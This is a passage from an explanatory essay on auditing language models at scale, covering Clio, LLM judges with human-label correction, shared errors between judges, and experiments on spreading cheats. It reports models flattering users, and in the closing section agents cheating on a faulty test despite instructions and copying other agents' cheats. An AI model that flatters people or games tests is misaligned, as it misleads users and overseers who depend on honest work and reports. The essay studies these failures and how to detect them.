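OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One change was to start training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test then judged the result partly by the same ratings. This resembles checking the health-care score against cost, which it was built to predict. A larger A/B test would only have shown with more certainty that users liked the new version.

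The company said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. The last change goes against the usual lesson of bulk auditing, because a few people who read closely had noticed something that was missing from the totals, since nobody was counting it.

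### Why text is harder to audit than yes-or-no decisions

A language model's answers are harder to grade than loans, which are either repaid or not, because an answer can be accurate but too long, or kind but misleading. People often disagree even on narrow questions about text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and had to define the correct answer as the one that most of 100 people chose.

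Complaints cannot replace bulk audits, because people report only what they notice and dislike. Suppose a service gives 50 answers with broken code and 200 that flatter the user into a bad decision. If 10% of the users who got broken code complain, but only 1% of those who were flattered do, the company receives five complaints about code and two about flattery, although flattery is four times as common.

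Users can even favor potentially harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or values, or take over personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got more thumbs-up than average. These users chose to give a rating, so the result may not hold for everyone, but it fits what happened at OpenAI.

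Some faults are easy to count once an auditor knows what to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Each mention was harmless on its own, and no test score fell, but a weekly count of the word on a control chart would have caught the trend. Auditors can also measure flattery, for instance by asking a model to judge the same essay twice, once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and recording how often it judges the user's version more favorably.

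### Sorting conversations without reading them

To find problems that nobody has thought to count, Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It uses a language model to do most of the reading:

1. Summarise each conversation by features such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Turn the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and group them into clusters.
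3. Write a title and description for each cluster, and arrange the clusters into broader categories.
4. Discard clusters with too few users or conversations, and any whose description still contains private information.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

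Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation reveals. In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which the company removed. For such investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, so the strongest privacy protections apply only to general research.

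Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare events and cannot prove that a problem is absent. Clio would probably also have had trouble detecting the misrouted requests, because the misrouting was unrelated to topic and so the affected conversations would not have formed a cluster. Other features, such as friction between the user and the model, might work better. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied Clio to 249,834 Claude conversations and used four measures of such friction. Comparing friction between servers or software versions would let Clio flag faults of that kind without anyone having to read the conversations.

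Every such measure depends on a model's judgement, and when a problem is rare, even a small error rate can make most flags false. Sharma and colleagues used Clio on 1.5 million conversations and found the most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. If a problem affects one conversation in 1,000 and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven flags are false.

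### Correcting a model's scores with human labels

Companies increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to score another's answers. A judge is cheap enough to score every conversation, but its errors tend to be in the same direction. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples given to a judge with its instructions. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. An equally large majority of rejections had little effect. Scoring more answers would not reduce this kind of error.

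A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtract it:

Corrected share = judge's share in the large set − (judge's share − people's share in the labelled set)

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot fails to answer users' questions. A judge scores 100,000 random conversations and marks 35% as failures. Staff then label another 1,000 random conversations, which the judge also scores.

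| | Judge says failure | Judge says fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say failure | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| People say fine | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

In the labelled set, the judge marks 34% as failures and people mark 30%, so the judge overstates the rate by 4 points. Subtracting those 4 points from 35% gives a corrected estimate of 31%.

The margin of error follows from a formula given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Let j be the judge's share in the large set of n conversations. In the labelled set of m conversations, let d be the share on which judge and people disagree, and b the judge's average excess. Then

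Variance = j(1 − j)/n + (d − b²)/m

The first term is tiny because n is large. The second is (0.10 − 0.0016)/1,000, which gives a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% margin of ±2 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of ±2.8 points, and it would take about 2,100 labels to match the corrected estimate's precision. The judge's uncorrected figure of 35% is wrong, although its margin of ±0.3 points makes it look far more precise.

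The saving shrinks when failures are rare. If people find 80 failures in 1,000 and the judge marks 120, of which 60 are real, the simple correction has a margin of error of 1.7 points, no better than the human labels alone. A refined version reduces the margin to 1.4 points by giving the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the human labels.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on real comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two models' answers. In each of 1,000 trials per pair of models, they gave the methods the human verdicts for a random tenth of the comparisons, about 40 to 50. For several combinations of judge and models, intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true rate, although they were meant to contain it 90% of the time. Intervals from the refined correction contained it close to 90% of the time for every combination. However,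 they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with about 25 for intervals based on the human labels alone. Some of the judges were barely better than guessing, so the correction removed their bias without adding any precision.

Better judges would help more, but the gain is limited. Kohli cites a proof that no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it scores. This limit matters most for the newest models, because a company may have no better model to judge them.

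The human labels also have to come from a random sample, which privacy can make hard to get. If staff may read only the conversations that users report, the correction measures the judge's error only on those conversations. A company could ask randomly chosen users for permission to read a conversation, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The labels can also go out of date, because an update that changes how the model writes may change the judge's errors, so the company needs some new labels after each release.

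### Mistakes that the judge shares

Correcting an average does not help when a company uses a second model to approve or reject answers one at a time. If both models make the same mistake, nobody sees a disagreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the risk in terms of p₁ and p₂, the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r, the correlation between their errors:

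Share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 7.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.3 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.1%.

The results for 15 open models show the same pattern. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the same activity. The March 2026 bug at Anthropic is a single case, but it also suggests that accuracy matters more than variety. Anthropic later asked two versions of Claude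 to review the faulty code, and only the newer one found the bug.

Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Dividing the number of judges by the bracket in the earlier variance formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

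Effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more similar judges to the panel could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

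Part of the shortfall may reflect questions on which people also disagree, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of it. In a separate test, in which models chose the better of two answers, the effective number was 2.0.

Researchers disagree about whether the overlap is growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models share more errors. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, in computer code, stronger models failed in more distinct ways. On its scale, 0 means that models fail independently. The most similar pair of weak models scored 2.40. The least similar pair of models scored 0.80, so even that pair failed together more often than expected by chance.

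Models' names are a poor guide to whether they make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. An auditor should instead measure the overlap in errors on a labelled sample from the task being audited, separately for each judge and each model it scores.

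An auditor without labels can catch some errors that models share by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, the auditor knows both are wrong without knowing which statement is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these cases make up a larger share of the errors of more consistent models.

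### Cheating that spreads between agents

Separate models can share errors because they resemble each other. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, can also pick up errors by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which they could pass one faulty test only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

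In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

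Vaid's smaller experiments changed only what an agent saw, so copying explains why neighbours behaved alike better than other causes do, such as a problem that tempts everyone. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44% when the shared record contained no cheats to 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. The size of the effect varied by model. The networks all used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the smaller tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

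In one experiment, case-by-case review did not stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied the behaviour, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected".

An auditor cannot treat agents that influence each other as independent observations. The 12 networks contained 2,292 agents besides the planted ones, or 191 each. If the correlation between two agents in the same network were 0.05, each network would give about as much information as 18 independent agents, and all 12 together about as much as 220. Vaid found that cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in tightly clustered ones, but notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. With even 600 independent agents in each kind of network, the gap would have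 been three standard errors wide, but the comparison actually rests on a handful of networks.

Audit results also depend on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so an audit of that problem alone would have found no violations.

Auditors therefore learn more by reading a few records from each of many teams than by reading many records from a few teams. Suppose a company runs 50 teams of 200 agents, again with a correlation of 0.05 within each team. Reading all 10,000 records gives as much information as about 910 independent observations. Reading 20 records from each team gives as much as about 510, for a tenth of the work. If all 10,000 agents shared one workspace and the correlation were the same, reading every record would give only as much as about 20.
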